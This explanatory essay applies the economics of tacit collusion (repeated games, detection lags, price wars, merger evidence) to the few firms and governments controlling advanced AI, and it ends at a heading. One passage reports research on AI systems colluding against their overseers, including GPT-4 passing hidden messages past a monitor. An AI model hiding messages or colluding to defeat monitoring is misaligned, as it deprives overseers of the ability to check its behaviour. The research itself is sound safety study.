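# Tacit Collusion Among the Few Firms and States That Control Advanced AI

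## What would it mean for the actors that control AI to collude tacitly?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments of the United States and China have more power over those companies than anyone else. If AI comes to do most of the work that now earns people a living, most people will have little left to bargain with. Even then, rivalry among these companies and governments could protect people, because each may want public favor, meaning the purchases, votes, legitimacy and cooperation that citizens can give or withhold. A company that treats its customers badly loses them to a competitor, and a party that neglects voters loses office. As long as these actors keep competing for public favor, people could go on receiving cheap services, an income and legal rights.

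The hope fails if citizens without work have nothing left that the rivals want, or if the rivals stop competing with one another, as sellers in ordinary markets sometimes do. Economists have worked out how a handful of firms can stop undercutting one another without ever agreeing to. They call this tacit collusion, and the reasoning is not limited to firms or prices.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on a blog of the AI developer OpenAI, explains why the stakes could be so high. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and therefore the consent of a great many people. Autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and tax revenue from data centers could end that need. Ball's remedy, taken from the founders of the United States, is to set power against power so that no small set of actors can dominate the rest. But this works only while the powerful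 keep opposing one another. Ball warns against control by an "oligopoly", a market with only a few sellers, and lists principles for avoiding it, but doesn't explain what would keep a few evenly matched powers from colluding.

Rivalry does not always help ordinary people either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) cites MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. It also cites Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), who warn that competition from cheap, fast-multiplying AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people. So the hope depends on competition in which the actor that treats people better gains on the others.

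### Two petrol stations

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and sell the same fuel, which costs each of them €1.50 a liter. Each owner can read the other's sign. If they compete for every driver, the price falls to about €1.50. Now suppose one owner raises the price to €1.70 and waits, and the other follows. Either could then win nearly all the customers by cutting the price to €1.69. Neither does, because the other would match the cut within the hour and both would sell the same amount of fuel as before at a lower price.

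In tacit collusion, rivals hold back from competing because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't, with no agreement between them. If petrol station owners phone each other and agree to charge €1.70, that is explicit collusion, as in a cartel. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) describes a Canadian case in which investigators found that fuel retailers had phoned one another to agree on prices, and some of the accused pleaded guilty.

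The owner who cuts the price to €1.69 defects, which means breaking the restraint to gain at the other's expense. A secret loyalty rebate is also a defection, but a safer one, because the other owner cannot see it on a sign. The price war that follows is the punishment. Whether the threat of punishment is enough to prevent defection depends on how patient the owners are, how fast they notice a cut, and other conditions set out in the theory of repeated games.

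Mutual accommodation is a broader term for any lasting situation, tacit or explicit, in which rivals leave one another's positions alone. The two owners would be accommodating each other if they held the price, didn't open second sites in each other's parts of town, and didn't object to each other's building permits. The term fits governments better than "collusion" does, because governments seldom sell the same thing at a posted price.

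High prices alone do not show collusion of either sort. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) distinguish collusion from what they call individual rivalry, in which each of a few sellers may charge well above cost because that is its most profitable response to present conditions, not because it fears retaliation. Suppose an owner would gain by cutting the price today if the other could not respond. If the owner still holds back for fear of the response, the two are colluding.

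Lawyers and economists also use the word "tacit" differently. Green and colleagues classify collusion by whether rivals communicate (or pay one another) to start the arrangement and to keep it running.

| Communication to start | Communication to keep it running | Economists' term | Lawyers' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | Explicit collusion | Explicit collusion |
| Yes | No | Explicit collusion | Tacit agreement |
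| No | No | Tacit collusion | Tacit coordination |

Two owners who meet once, fix a scheme and never speak again are therefore colluding explicitly in the economist's sense. Green and colleagues doubt that rivals often manage to collude without communicating at all. The owners could usually settle on any of several prices and divide the gains in several ways, so somebody has to propose a plan. Petrol stations are about the easiest case, because they sell identical fuel and display their prices. AI companies would find it harder to collude without communicating, because they sell differing products, often under private contracts.

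### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which require an agreement between two or more parties. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement. The law requires an agreement partly because tacit collusion is hard to forbid in practice. A court can order two fuel station owners to stop phoning each other, but to forbid tacit collusion it would have to order each owner to ignore the other's posted prices, or work out the right price of fuel and impose it. A seller who matches a rival's price may also be competing hard.

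The boundary is unclear because courts look for some element of coordination beyond parallel conduct and have wide discretion over what counts. Green and colleagues quote a description of it as "indistinct".

European Union law is broadly similar. It bans agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, while tacit collusion, as Ivaldi and colleagues explain, falls under "collective dominance", meaning market power that several firms hold together. The American counterpart is "coordinated effects". Authorities use both concepts mainly in merger review, where they try to stop a market from becoming so concentrated that firms can easily hold back from competing without an agreement.

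Because tacit collusion is mostly legal, a lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that AI companies are competing. Developers who openly agreed to slow down for safety would also run a greater legal risk than developers who stopped cutting prices without any agreement, regardless of which did the public more good. No antitrust authority oversees governments' dealings with each other.

### The actors

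As of December 2026 these are the parties that could compete or hold back:

- The leading US developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta is close behind, as is xAI, which the Chinese business site 钛媒体, in *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026), counts among four American giants and which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX.
- The Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, and they compete largely through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a rotating cast of dozens.
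- The cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the computing power that AI runs on. The three largest had 74 percent of the world market in 2023, according to a 2026 policy brief, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*.
- Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips, with about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023 by the same brief's figures.
- The US government has staked its claim to leadership on having the most advanced models, a bet that Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.
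- The Chinese government presents its country's open models as a gift to poorer nations, at least in its state media. 闫 (2026), in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, a dispatch of the Xinhua news agency, credits them with closing a global "intelligence gap".

The groups overlap, since Google is both a developer and a cloud company. The countries compete with each other, as do the firms. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes this rivalry, from models to data centers and power grids.

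The number of frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, depends on the measure. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls the contest a two-horse race. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, counts three, adding Google. The OECD brief counts eight that offer the best performance available at a given price, up from two developers three years earlier, but still calls the market "highly oligopolistic". In the Arena ranking of user preferences for the week of November 16, published by the technology site IT之家 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's models took the first three places and Meta's the fourth, and no Chinese model was in the top twenty. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge the best Chinese open models capable of many of the coding and agent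 tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. Buyers who want only the strongest model have two or three sellers to choose from, but there are many more for everyday work, so the leaders would gain less from restraint there.

### What they could hold back

Petrol stations have little to compete on except price, but AI companies and governments could compete less hard with one another in at least four ways, and restraint in one does not imply restraint in the others.

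Developers could collude tacitly on price by no longer undercutting each other's subscriptions and business rates. Parekh reports that the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI have exactly the same list price. This does not prove collusion, because the two companies' best public models also tie on an independent index of capability, and sellers competing hard for the same customers with equally good products would end up with matching prices too. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing the companies' costs and private discounts.

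They could also limit quality and slow progress. A developer might keep a stronger model unreleased, or spend less on the next one, because it expects its rivals to do the same, and to speed up if it doesn't. Economists are familiar with this kind of collusion, and Ivaldi and colleagues discuss capacity, investment and research as well as prices. Two governments could collude in the same way if each held off funding a crash program for as long as the other did.

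Concessions to citizens include cheap access to AI, cash transfers and rights. Companies already make some of these concessions to win users. Parekh notes that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day and most pay nothing. Restraint in offering concessions would mean that every developer cut back its free service at about the same time, or that every political party dropped its promise of a basic income, each confident that no rival would win over the people it had let down.

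Finally, the actors could stop attacking one another's political position. A company can campaign against a rival's government contracts, and a state can appeal directly to another state's citizens. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, predicted that companies and states with powerful AI would turn public opinion against their opponents, but would also strike deals in which each gives the other something it wants and gets to carry on with its own plans. Such mutual accommodation may harm citizens more than a high price would, because an actor has less reason to seek the public's support when its rivals leave it alone.

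Hadshar also sketches a future in which some of these kinds of competition continue and others end. Elections continue, nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what information people see. Candidates still compete over concessions and people are getting richer, but the actors who matter have settled everything else among themselves. The scenario is coherent, though it is not a forecast backed by evidence.

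Restraint on speed differs from the other kinds because the public may gain from it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, warns that states may race for AI capabilities in destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance. If the race raises the chance of a war or an irreversible accident, rivals who slow down together protect people outside the race as well as themselves. This is the argument for a pacing agreement, an understanding among frontier developers to slow or limit the advance of their models, of the kind that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. Ball emphasizes setting power against power, but accepts that a small category of serious risks requires collective action and wants that action kept narrow. Slowing down would also delay better medicines and tools, and an understanding about speed could spread to what the companies charge.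 Still, a public gain is plausible here, while it is much harder to see what citizens would gain from higher prices, smaller transfers or a truce among the people who govern them. Calling conduct collusion therefore describes how the rivals sustain it, while whether it does harm depends on what they are holding back.

### Owners and agents

The collusion discussed here is among the people and institutions that own or govern AI, but AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, can also collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and stresses that it can arise without any developer intending it, because the systems may learn that colluding benefits them.

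Hammond and colleagues take their main example from German petrol stations, many of which began around 2017 to use software that adjusts prices in light of past prices, competitors and the weather. After adoption, margins rose by 28 percent in local markets with two stations, and by 9 percent across all markets with more than one. The stations did not need to communicate for this to happen. Hammond and colleagues see the results as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude.

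In the German case, the owners profited from the software's restraint, whether or not they had intended to. Agents could also cooperate against their owners. Several methods for keeping AI safe use one system to check another, and they fail if the two systems secretly cooperate. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), described by Hammond and colleagues, the language model GPT-4, now long out of date, passed hidden messages 26 percent of the time despite an equally capable monitor. Such agents may have the same goals rather than competing ones, in which case they have no incentive to defect. It is also unclear what counts as communication between two copies of the same model, which makes tacit collusion harder to distinguish from explicit collusion.

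Either kind of collusion can occur without the other. Anthropic and OpenAI could compete fiercely while their customers' pricing agents learned to keep prices high. The heads of two companies could also reach an understanding while every AI system they owned followed its instructions exactly. Making AI agents obedient would not prevent that understanding, and might make it easier to carry out, since fewer employees would have to go along with it.

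## When can rivals sustain cooperation without an agreement?

Prices at the two petrol stations stay high only while neither owner would gain by undercutting the other, whether people or software set them. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to what the others did before. An owner who expected to sell fuel for only one day would undercut the other, because the other would have no chance to retaliate.

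### Gains now against losses later

Suppose drivers buy 10,000 liters a day from the two stations together. At €1.70 a liter, 20 cents above cost, the stations earn €2,000 a day, or €1,000 each. An owner who cuts the price to €1.69 and takes every customer earns €1,900 that day. If the other owner then goes back to selling at cost for good, both earn nothing from the next day on. The defector gains €900 once and loses €1,000 on every later day.

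The general condition for collusion to last needs three profit terms and a measure of patience:

- πC is a firm's profit per period while everyone colludes (€1,000 here).
- πD is its profit in the period when it defects (€1,900).
- πN is its profit per period during the punishment (zero). The N stands for Nash equilibrium, a situation in which each firm is doing the best it can given what the others do.
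- δ is the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next period's gains relative to this period's. If a firm can lend and borrow at interest rate r, then δ = 1/(1 + r), which is 0.91 for a yearly rate of 10 percent.

A firm that keeps colluding earns πC + δπC + δ²πC and so on, which adds up to πC/(1 − δ). A firm that defects earns πD once and πN ever after, a total of πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Collusion lasts if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

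δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor at which collusion can last. It rises with the gain from defecting and falls as the punishment gets harsher. For the two stations it is 900/1,900, or 0.47. Since a period here is one day, even an owner who discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a discount factor above 0.999 and will keep charging the collusive price. The same condition applies to governments if the three terms stand for whatever a government values, though they are much harder to quantify.

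A threat of punishment also has to be believable. If a price war would hurt the punisher too, the defector may expect the punisher not to go through with it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, solved this problem by having all firms respond to any defection by returning permanently to the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A firm whose rival sells at cost can do no better than sell at cost too, so neither firm has a reason to end the price war. In Friedman's model, the threat deters defection, so firms never have to carry it out.

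Firms can also retaliate more harshly. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted rival. Such a punishment costs the punishers money in the short run, so they need a long-term reason to carry it out.

The condition also shows why unequal rivals find it harder to collude. Suppose one station owner buys fuel at €1.46 while the other still pays €1.50, and they split the market equally at €1.70. The low-cost owner earns 12 cents per liter of total demand by colluding and almost 24 cents by defecting. In a price war, that owner can still sell to everyone just below €1.50 and earn 4 cents. The low-cost owner's critical discount factor is therefore (24 − 12)/(24 − 4), or 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the other. Giving the low-cost owner a larger market share would reduce that owner's incentive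 to defect, but the high-cost owner would then have more to gain by defecting.

### How many firms, and how fast they respond

Now suppose n identical firms sell the same product and split a total collusive profit of Π per period equally, so each earns Π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures almost all of Π, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Each additional firm makes collusion harder, because a firm with a smaller share has more customers to gain by undercutting and less collusive profit to lose.

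Estimates of the number of frontier AI developers run from two to eight, so the table covers that range. Its last two columns express the critical discount factor as an interest rate and as a length of time.

| Number of firms | Critical discount factor | Highest yearly interest rate at which collusion lasts, if rivals respond after one year | Longest detection lag at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
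| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 2.3 years |
| 8 | 0.875 | 14% | 1.4 years |

The detection lag is the time rivals take to notice a defection and respond. If it lasts T periods, the defector collects the whole market's profit T times before the price war starts, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. For four firms, δ^T must be at least 0.75. At 10 percent interest, δ^T is 0.751 for a lag of three years and 0.683 for a lag of four, so the firms can collude if they would notice cheating within three years but not if they would take four.

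The three-year figure assumes that the market will go on forever. If there is a chance h each year that the game ends, for instance because an outsider's invention makes the existing firms' products worthless, a firm has to discount future profits for that risk as well as for interest, and δ becomes (1 − h)/(1 + r). With h at 20 percent and interest at 10 percent, δ is 0.727. That is below the 0.75 that four firms need, so they could not collude even if they noticed every defection within a year. At that interest rate, they could tolerate a yearly risk of up to 17.5 percent. This calculation assumes that the firms' actions don't affect the risk, but a defection that won a permanent lead would itself end the game and escape punishment.

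Cooperation is harder to sustain when the end date is known than when it is uncertain. In the last round nobody fears punishment, so everyone defects. In the round before it, nobody has any future cooperation to protect, so everyone defects then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that people still often cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that each player sees a small chance that the other will retaliate even when retaliating isn't in its interest.

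Growth, by contrast, makes collusion easier to sustain because future profits count for more. If profits grow at a steady rate g, δ is multiplied by (1 + g). Growth of a little over 3 percent a year would be enough to make collusion sustainable again among the four firms facing a 20 percent risk. In an industry growing as fast as AI, this effect would far outweigh the others if the number of sellers stayed the same. But Ivaldi and colleagues note that growing markets also tend to attract new firms, and courts and the European Commission have usually treated growth as an obstacle to collusion.

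Taken literally, the formula overstates how easy it is to collude. If rivals respond to a defection within a month and the annual interest rate is 10 percent, it implies that as many as 126 identical firms could hold a monopoly price, which is implausible. The formula leaves out how hard it is to settle on a price to defend, and to detect a defection when prices are secret.

### Catching a secret price cut

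Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats collusion as a problem of policing. A firm that secretly undercuts the others earns more than one that keeps to the common price, but the advantage disappears once the others find out and match the cut. Enforcement therefore consists mostly of detecting cheating. Firms that detect cheating slowly have to keep their price close to the competitive one, where undercutting gains little.

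It is nearly impossible to keep discounts secret when selling to many small customers. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller who gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being found out, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. Stigler therefore expected colluding firms to charge small buyers the full price while secretly offering discounts to large ones. He also expected collusion to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder learns what the others offered. He expected it to work badly where the large buyers keep changing, as in construction, because a firm that loses a one-off contract can't tell whether a rival undercut it.

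Firms that cannot see each other's prices have to infer cheating from the customers they lose. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing a dice game against someone who may be using a loaded die. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds can't conclude much from losing 20 out of 50, but losing 400 out of 1,000 would be hard to explain as bad luck. The detection lag in the formula therefore depends partly on how many contracts a firm competes for, and a firm with a few large contracts a year may need several years to become suspicious.

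Stigler calculated how much business a cheating firm could take from its rivals without being detected. In a market with ten sellers and 100 buyers, 90 percent of whom normally return to the same seller, the firm could take extra business worth 5.4 percent of its usual sales from any one rival without exceeding normal variation. Doing this to all nine would increase its sales by about half. If the nine pooled their sales records, they would detect the cheating once the firm's sales had grown by about 29 percent. Exchanging such records is a facilitating practice, meaning conduct that makes collusion easier, whatever its purpose.

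Stigler's evidence was thin, as he admitted. In 1939, the US steel products whose actual prices varied most from sale to sale also had the largest average discounts from the list price. He took the variation as a sign of poor information, but large discounts for some buyers would have made prices vary even if information had been good.

He extended the argument beyond price. Firms can collude more easily when they can identify a policy that is best for all of them. He argued that they often can for favorable legislation, but less easily for directions of research, where the options are vague. By that reasoning, AI companies would find it easier to support the same regulations than to jointly hold back their research. Collusion is also easier on things rivals can see, such as advertising and product quality, than on private licensing deals, which they may never learn about.

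### Price wars when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that colluding firms may have to fight price wars even if none ever cheats. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not the others' output. The price depends on total output and on demand, which fluctuates at random and which no firm observes directly. A low price could therefore mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell.

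The firms deal with this by setting a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm keeps its output low. If the price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce as much as they would in ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods before lowering output again. A firm that secretly produced more would earn a higher profit now but make a price war more likely. If the firms have set the trigger price and the length of the war correctly, the expected loss from a price war offsets the extra profit, so no firm overproduces.

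In that case only weak demand ever sets off a price war, and the firms know it. They still fight the price war because otherwise each firm would overproduce and blame the low price on weak demand.

The economist Jean Tirole simplified the model to two firms that set prices in a market where demand sometimes vanishes for a period. Ivaldi and colleagues give the equations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a price war has to last two periods if demand vanishes in 10 percent of periods, and eight if it vanishes in 40 percent. Above about 44 percent, no price war is long enough to deter cheating. Colluding firms therefore earn less as their information gets worse, even though neither cheats.

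Green and Porter argued that recurrent price wars can help sustain collusion. Economists had often read them instead as a series of failed attempts to form a cartel, and therefore as a reason for governments to leave an industry alone. If Green and Porter are right, a sudden round of price cuts among AI companies would not prove that the companies were competing. To tell competition from collusion, an observer would have to know whether prices recovered afterwards without any change in costs.

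Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) assumes that firms can see current demand, and makes a different prediction about timing. A firm that undercuts its rivals during a boom captures unusually large sales. The punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to normal, so it costs the firm no more than usual. To remove the temptation, colluding firms have to lower their price when demand is high. In a two-firm example by Ivaldi and colleagues, a boom that lifts demand 50 percent above average raises the critical discount factor from 0.50 to 0.60. A temporary boom has the opposite effect to steady growth because it makes today's profits large compared with the future profits that a defector puts at risk.

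Rotemberg and Saloner offered three pieces of evidence:

- **Cars.** An analysis of the US car industry by Timothy Bresnahan found that prices fitted a model of competition in 1955, when output rose 45 percent, and a model of collusion in the slower years on either side.
- **Railroads.** A cartel of railroads between Chicago and New York had its worst price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years between 1880 and 1886 in which it carried the most wheat. Low fares may have attracted some of that traffic, but the competing lake route also stayed closed for longer than in most other years, which would have raised demand for rail regardless of price.
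- **Cement.** US cement prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall when the economy grew faster. Rotemberg and Saloner conceded that their calculation left out other influences, such as the capacity of cement plants.

Seven years of railroad data and three years of car sales are too little evidence to settle when price wars occur. Green and Porter's model suggests that the railroads' price wars should follow unexpectedly weak demand, but Porter found no support for this when he tested it on the same cartel. The two models are still compatible, because Green and Porter's describes firms that can't observe demand and the other describes firms that can.

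### Why the theory cannot predict collusion

Patient players can sustain many kinds of cooperation. Under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it can last as an equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version in which players would actually carry out every threat, though it needs an extra technical condition when there are more than two players.

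The petrol stations could therefore sustain a price of either €1.55 or €1.70, however the owners split the customers. They could also sell at cost every day, no matter how patient the owners are, because an owner who expects the other to sell at cost has no reason to do anything else.

Passing the incentive test therefore shows that collusion is possible, but not that it happens. If identical firms that compete on price are too impatient to pass it, they cannot collude tacitly at all. The price war already leaves a defector with nothing, and no threat could be harsher because a firm can always avoid losses by refusing to sell. Where products differ, firms still earn something during ordinary competition, so a harsher punishment might sustain collusion that Friedman's cannot.

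Folk theorems also explain only how firms can run a collusive scheme, not how they start one, as Green and colleagues point out. In Green and Porter's model, firms never need to communicate once the scheme is in place, but even Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that the firms had explicitly agreed on it beforehand. Firms would find it hard to arrive at a trigger price and a fixed length for the price war by guesswork.

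### Raising prices without talking

Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, asks what firms can achieve if they understand each other only roughly. In his model, every firm knows that the others will at least match a price increase, up to the highest price the firms could sustain, and that if any firm fails to match, all will return to competitive prices for good. But no firm knows who will raise the price first, when, or by how much.

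Firms can reach even this much understanding without exchanging assurances. They can learn by example, as the two petrol stations did when one raised its price and the other followed. An executive can also describe the policy in public. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the head of the truck-rental company U-Haul did this in an earnings announcement by stressing the company's "price leadership". General Electric and Westinghouse both switched to publishing fixed, non-negotiable prices for turbine generators and then colluded tacitly, with one leading and the other matching.

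Raising prices without an agreement is difficult because one firm has to go first, and it loses customers until the others follow. Harrington cites a study of Quebec City in which a petrol station priced more than two cents above the cheapest in the city lost between 35 and 50 percent of its daily sales. In Perth, Australia, Shell led the market's prices more than 85 percent of the time until a new law made stations set their prices a day ahead. The leader then lost sales for a full day, and Shell, BP and Caltex began to share the lead much more evenly.

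At the competitive price, the leader loses almost nothing by raising its price a little, because a slight change in either direction barely affects its profit. The cost of going first grows as the price climbs. The price stops rising when the leader would lose as much by going first as it would gain once the others had matched it. All the firms would be better off at a higher price and could sustain it if they got there, but none of them wants to raise its price first.

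Harrington rules out a firm going higher in the expectation that a rival will lead the next increase, by working backwards from the highest sustainable price. Nobody will go beyond that price, so a firm that raised its own price to that level could expect only to be matched, which would not make the increase worthwhile. The highest price that anyone will lead to is therefore one step lower. The same reasoning applies at each step down until the price is low enough that being matched is sufficient to make leading profitable.

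In Harrington's numerical example, the products differ somewhat, the discount factor is 0.7, and the competitive price is 0.91. A monopoly would charge 5.00. At that price, a firm would earn 2.50 per period by colluding, 7.56 by defecting and 0.83 in the price war. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.75, so the firms are slightly too impatient to sustain the monopoly price. If they could talk, they could agree on 4.47, the highest price they can sustain. By only leading and matching price increases, they reach 2.13. That is less than a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it gives them about half of the extra profit a monopoly would make, because the first increases add the most profit.

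The gap between tacit and explicit collusion is widest for moderately patient firms like these. Very impatient firms cannot sustain much of a price increase by either method, while very patient ones are so willing to lead price increases that talking adds little. The gap can also close when one firm is much more patient than the others, because it will keep leading increases until the price reaches the highest level the least patient firm will accept.

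Green and colleagues reach a similar ranking for a different reason. Harrington's firms can see everything but lack a leader, whereas Green and colleagues consider rivals who cannot fully check on each other. They illustrate this with invented figures for two petrol stations that pay $2 a gallon and would earn the most together by charging about $3. At that price, each owner would be tempted to win customers with better service or hidden rebates. The owners might manage $2.10 without communicating, $2.15 after a single conversation, and $3 only if they stayed in touch.

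Both obstacles would be more serious for a developer that slowed its research in the hope that others would follow. A petrol station that raises its price can see within hours whether its rival has matched it, and can return to the old price the same day. A developer might wait months to find out whether its rivals had slowed down too, and by then it would have lost ground that it could not quickly recover.

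## Which conditions for collusion does the evidence support?

Outsiders cannot observe a firm's discount factor, so competition authorities look for market features that make collusion easier or harder. Ivaldi and colleagues give the standard list of conditions that favor it: few firms, similar firms, barriers to entry, frequent interaction, transparency, slow innovation, growing demand, contact in several markets, weak buyers, and no "maverick" firm that refuses to go along. Experiments support the first two conditions when rivals cannot talk, but when they can, they often collude even if neither condition holds.

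### The checklist

Having few firms weakens the incentive to undercut and also makes it easier to find a price and a division of the market that everyone accepts. The effect on incentives shrinks as the number of firms grows. A merger that reduces three firms to two lowers the critical discount factor by 25 percent, but one that reduces five to four lowers it by only 6 percent.

Firms also collude more easily when they are alike. A firm with a better product is as hard to discipline as the station owner with the cheaper fuel. A firm with more capacity can serve more of the customers it wins, and its smaller rivals have too little to punish it. If one of two firms has twice the other's capacity, the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.67, even when they divide the market in the way that best supports collusion.

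Without barriers to entry, high prices attract newcomers who compete away future profits, so a colluding firm has less to lose by undercutting the others. If there is an even chance each period that a newcomer will force the price down to cost, two firms need a discount factor of 0.67 to sustain collusion, instead of 0.50. Innovation has a similar effect, whether the breakthrough comes from an outsider or from one of the colluding firms. If there is a 50 percent chance each period of an invention that drives the other firm out, two firms cannot collude at all. Growing demand helps collusion mainly where barriers keep newcomers out.

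Rivals who interact frequently can punish a defection sooner. The US government has countered this by buying vaccines in bulk, which gives each seller more to gain from undercutting its rivals and makes them wait longer for a chance to retaliate. Any large buyer can do the same, so collusion is easier when buyers are small and scattered.

Transparency helps firms collude by letting them see when a rival defects, so they can punish it. Recent figures for individual firms help more than industry totals or old data. But even firms that see everything their rivals do may disagree about what counts as a defection. If their products differ, for example, they may disagree about whether a better product or a Christmas promotion breaks the understanding.

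A maverick may have unusual costs or products, or may be impatient. The other firms can sometimes keep it colluding by giving it a larger market share. Suppose two of three firms have a discount factor of 0.8. Each needs at least 20 percent of the market to keep colluding, which leaves up to 60 percent for the third. That is enough for a maverick with a discount factor as low as 0.4. If the maverick were less patient than that, no division of the market would keep all three colluding.

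Firms that compete in several markets can use their profits in one to secure cooperation in another. Suppose two petrol chains are the only sellers in one town and share a second, equally profitable town with an independent station. All three have a discount factor of 0.6, which is enough for two firms to collude but not for three. The chains can leave the independent 40 percent of the second town, just enough to make it cooperate, and take 30 percent each. Neither chain would settle for 30 percent if it sold only there, but a price war would also cost it its profits in the first town. Contact in several markets can also help when each firm is stronger in a different one, because their advantages can balance out. It adds nothing if the markets and firms are identical, because a firm can defect everywhere at once, which multiplies its gain and its loss equally.

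Brand loyalty makes undercutting less rewarding but also makes a price war less damaging, so its effect on collusion is ambiguous. Where customers want the product most others use, undercutting may win a lasting lead, which makes collusion harder. Rivals that own shares in each other gain less by taking each other's customers.

Ivaldi and colleagues give some conditions more weight than others, and consider collusion unlikely wherever entry is easy, interaction is rare or innovation drives the market. They also think firms are very unlikely to collude on research, because its results are uncertain, slow to arrive and hard for rivals to monitor. Collusion on capacity can be harder to sustain in a stagnant market, because once a firm has built a long-lasting plant, its rivals may have no choice but to adapt. In a growing market, they can retaliate by building the next plant first.

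### Rivals who cannot talk

Economists test how the number of firms and their symmetry affect collusion by paying people to act as firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) pooled 19 earlier studies in which two to five identical firms repeatedly chose how much to produce, without communicating. On average, only pairs produced less than they would have in ordinary competition, according to *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008). In new experiments by Huck and colleagues, pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three came close to ordinary competition, and groups of four or more never colluded.

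Davies and Olczak also describe an experiment by Fonseca and Normann (2008) on symmetry, in which two or three firms with limited capacity set prices for at least 30 rounds. Prices were highest with two equal firms, followed by two unequal firms, three equal firms and three unequal firms. The effect of symmetry is good evidence about collusion, because in a single round without collusion the unequal firms should have charged more than the equal ones. The effect of numbers is harder to interpret, since two firms should charge more than three even without collusion.

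Participants in such experiments are mostly students playing for small sums for about an hour. Executives may have watched their rivals for years and learned how far to trust them. Tacit collusion could therefore be possible among more firms in real markets than in the laboratory.

Researchers can seldom establish that firms outside the laboratory are colluding tacitly. Davies, Olczak and Coles therefore studied where the European Commission expected tacit collusion. Among more than 2,400 merger reports from 1990 to 2004, they found 62 in which the Commission had seriously considered whether a merger would lead to it. The Commission intervened in 25 of these mergers. Those 25 covered 222 markets. The Commission objected to likely tacit collusion in 29 of the markets and to the dominance of a single firm in 89, and raised no objection in the other 104.

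Each merger covered closely related markets, such as tin cans of different sizes or in different countries. The researchers assumed that entry barriers, transparency and the other conditions were the same across the markets in a merger, so they attributed different decisions to different market shares. A model using only the shares of the two largest firms correctly predicted 79 percent of the decisions. If the largest firm would have 45 percent of a market, the model predicts an objection to tacit collusion only when the second would have more than 35 percent. If the second would have between 18 and 35 percent, the model predicts no objection, presumably because that firm is large enough to restrain the leader but too different from it to collude.

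The Commission therefore feared tacit collusion mainly between two large firms of similar size, which fits the laboratory results. But the decisions are weak confirmation, because they record officials' predictions, and the officials were applying guidelines based on the same theory as the checklist. Officials also became more reluctant to predict tacit collusion. In 13 further mergers between May 2004 and mid-2007, covering 274 markets, the Commission cited possible tacit collusion as a reason to intervene in only two markets.

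### Rivals who can talk

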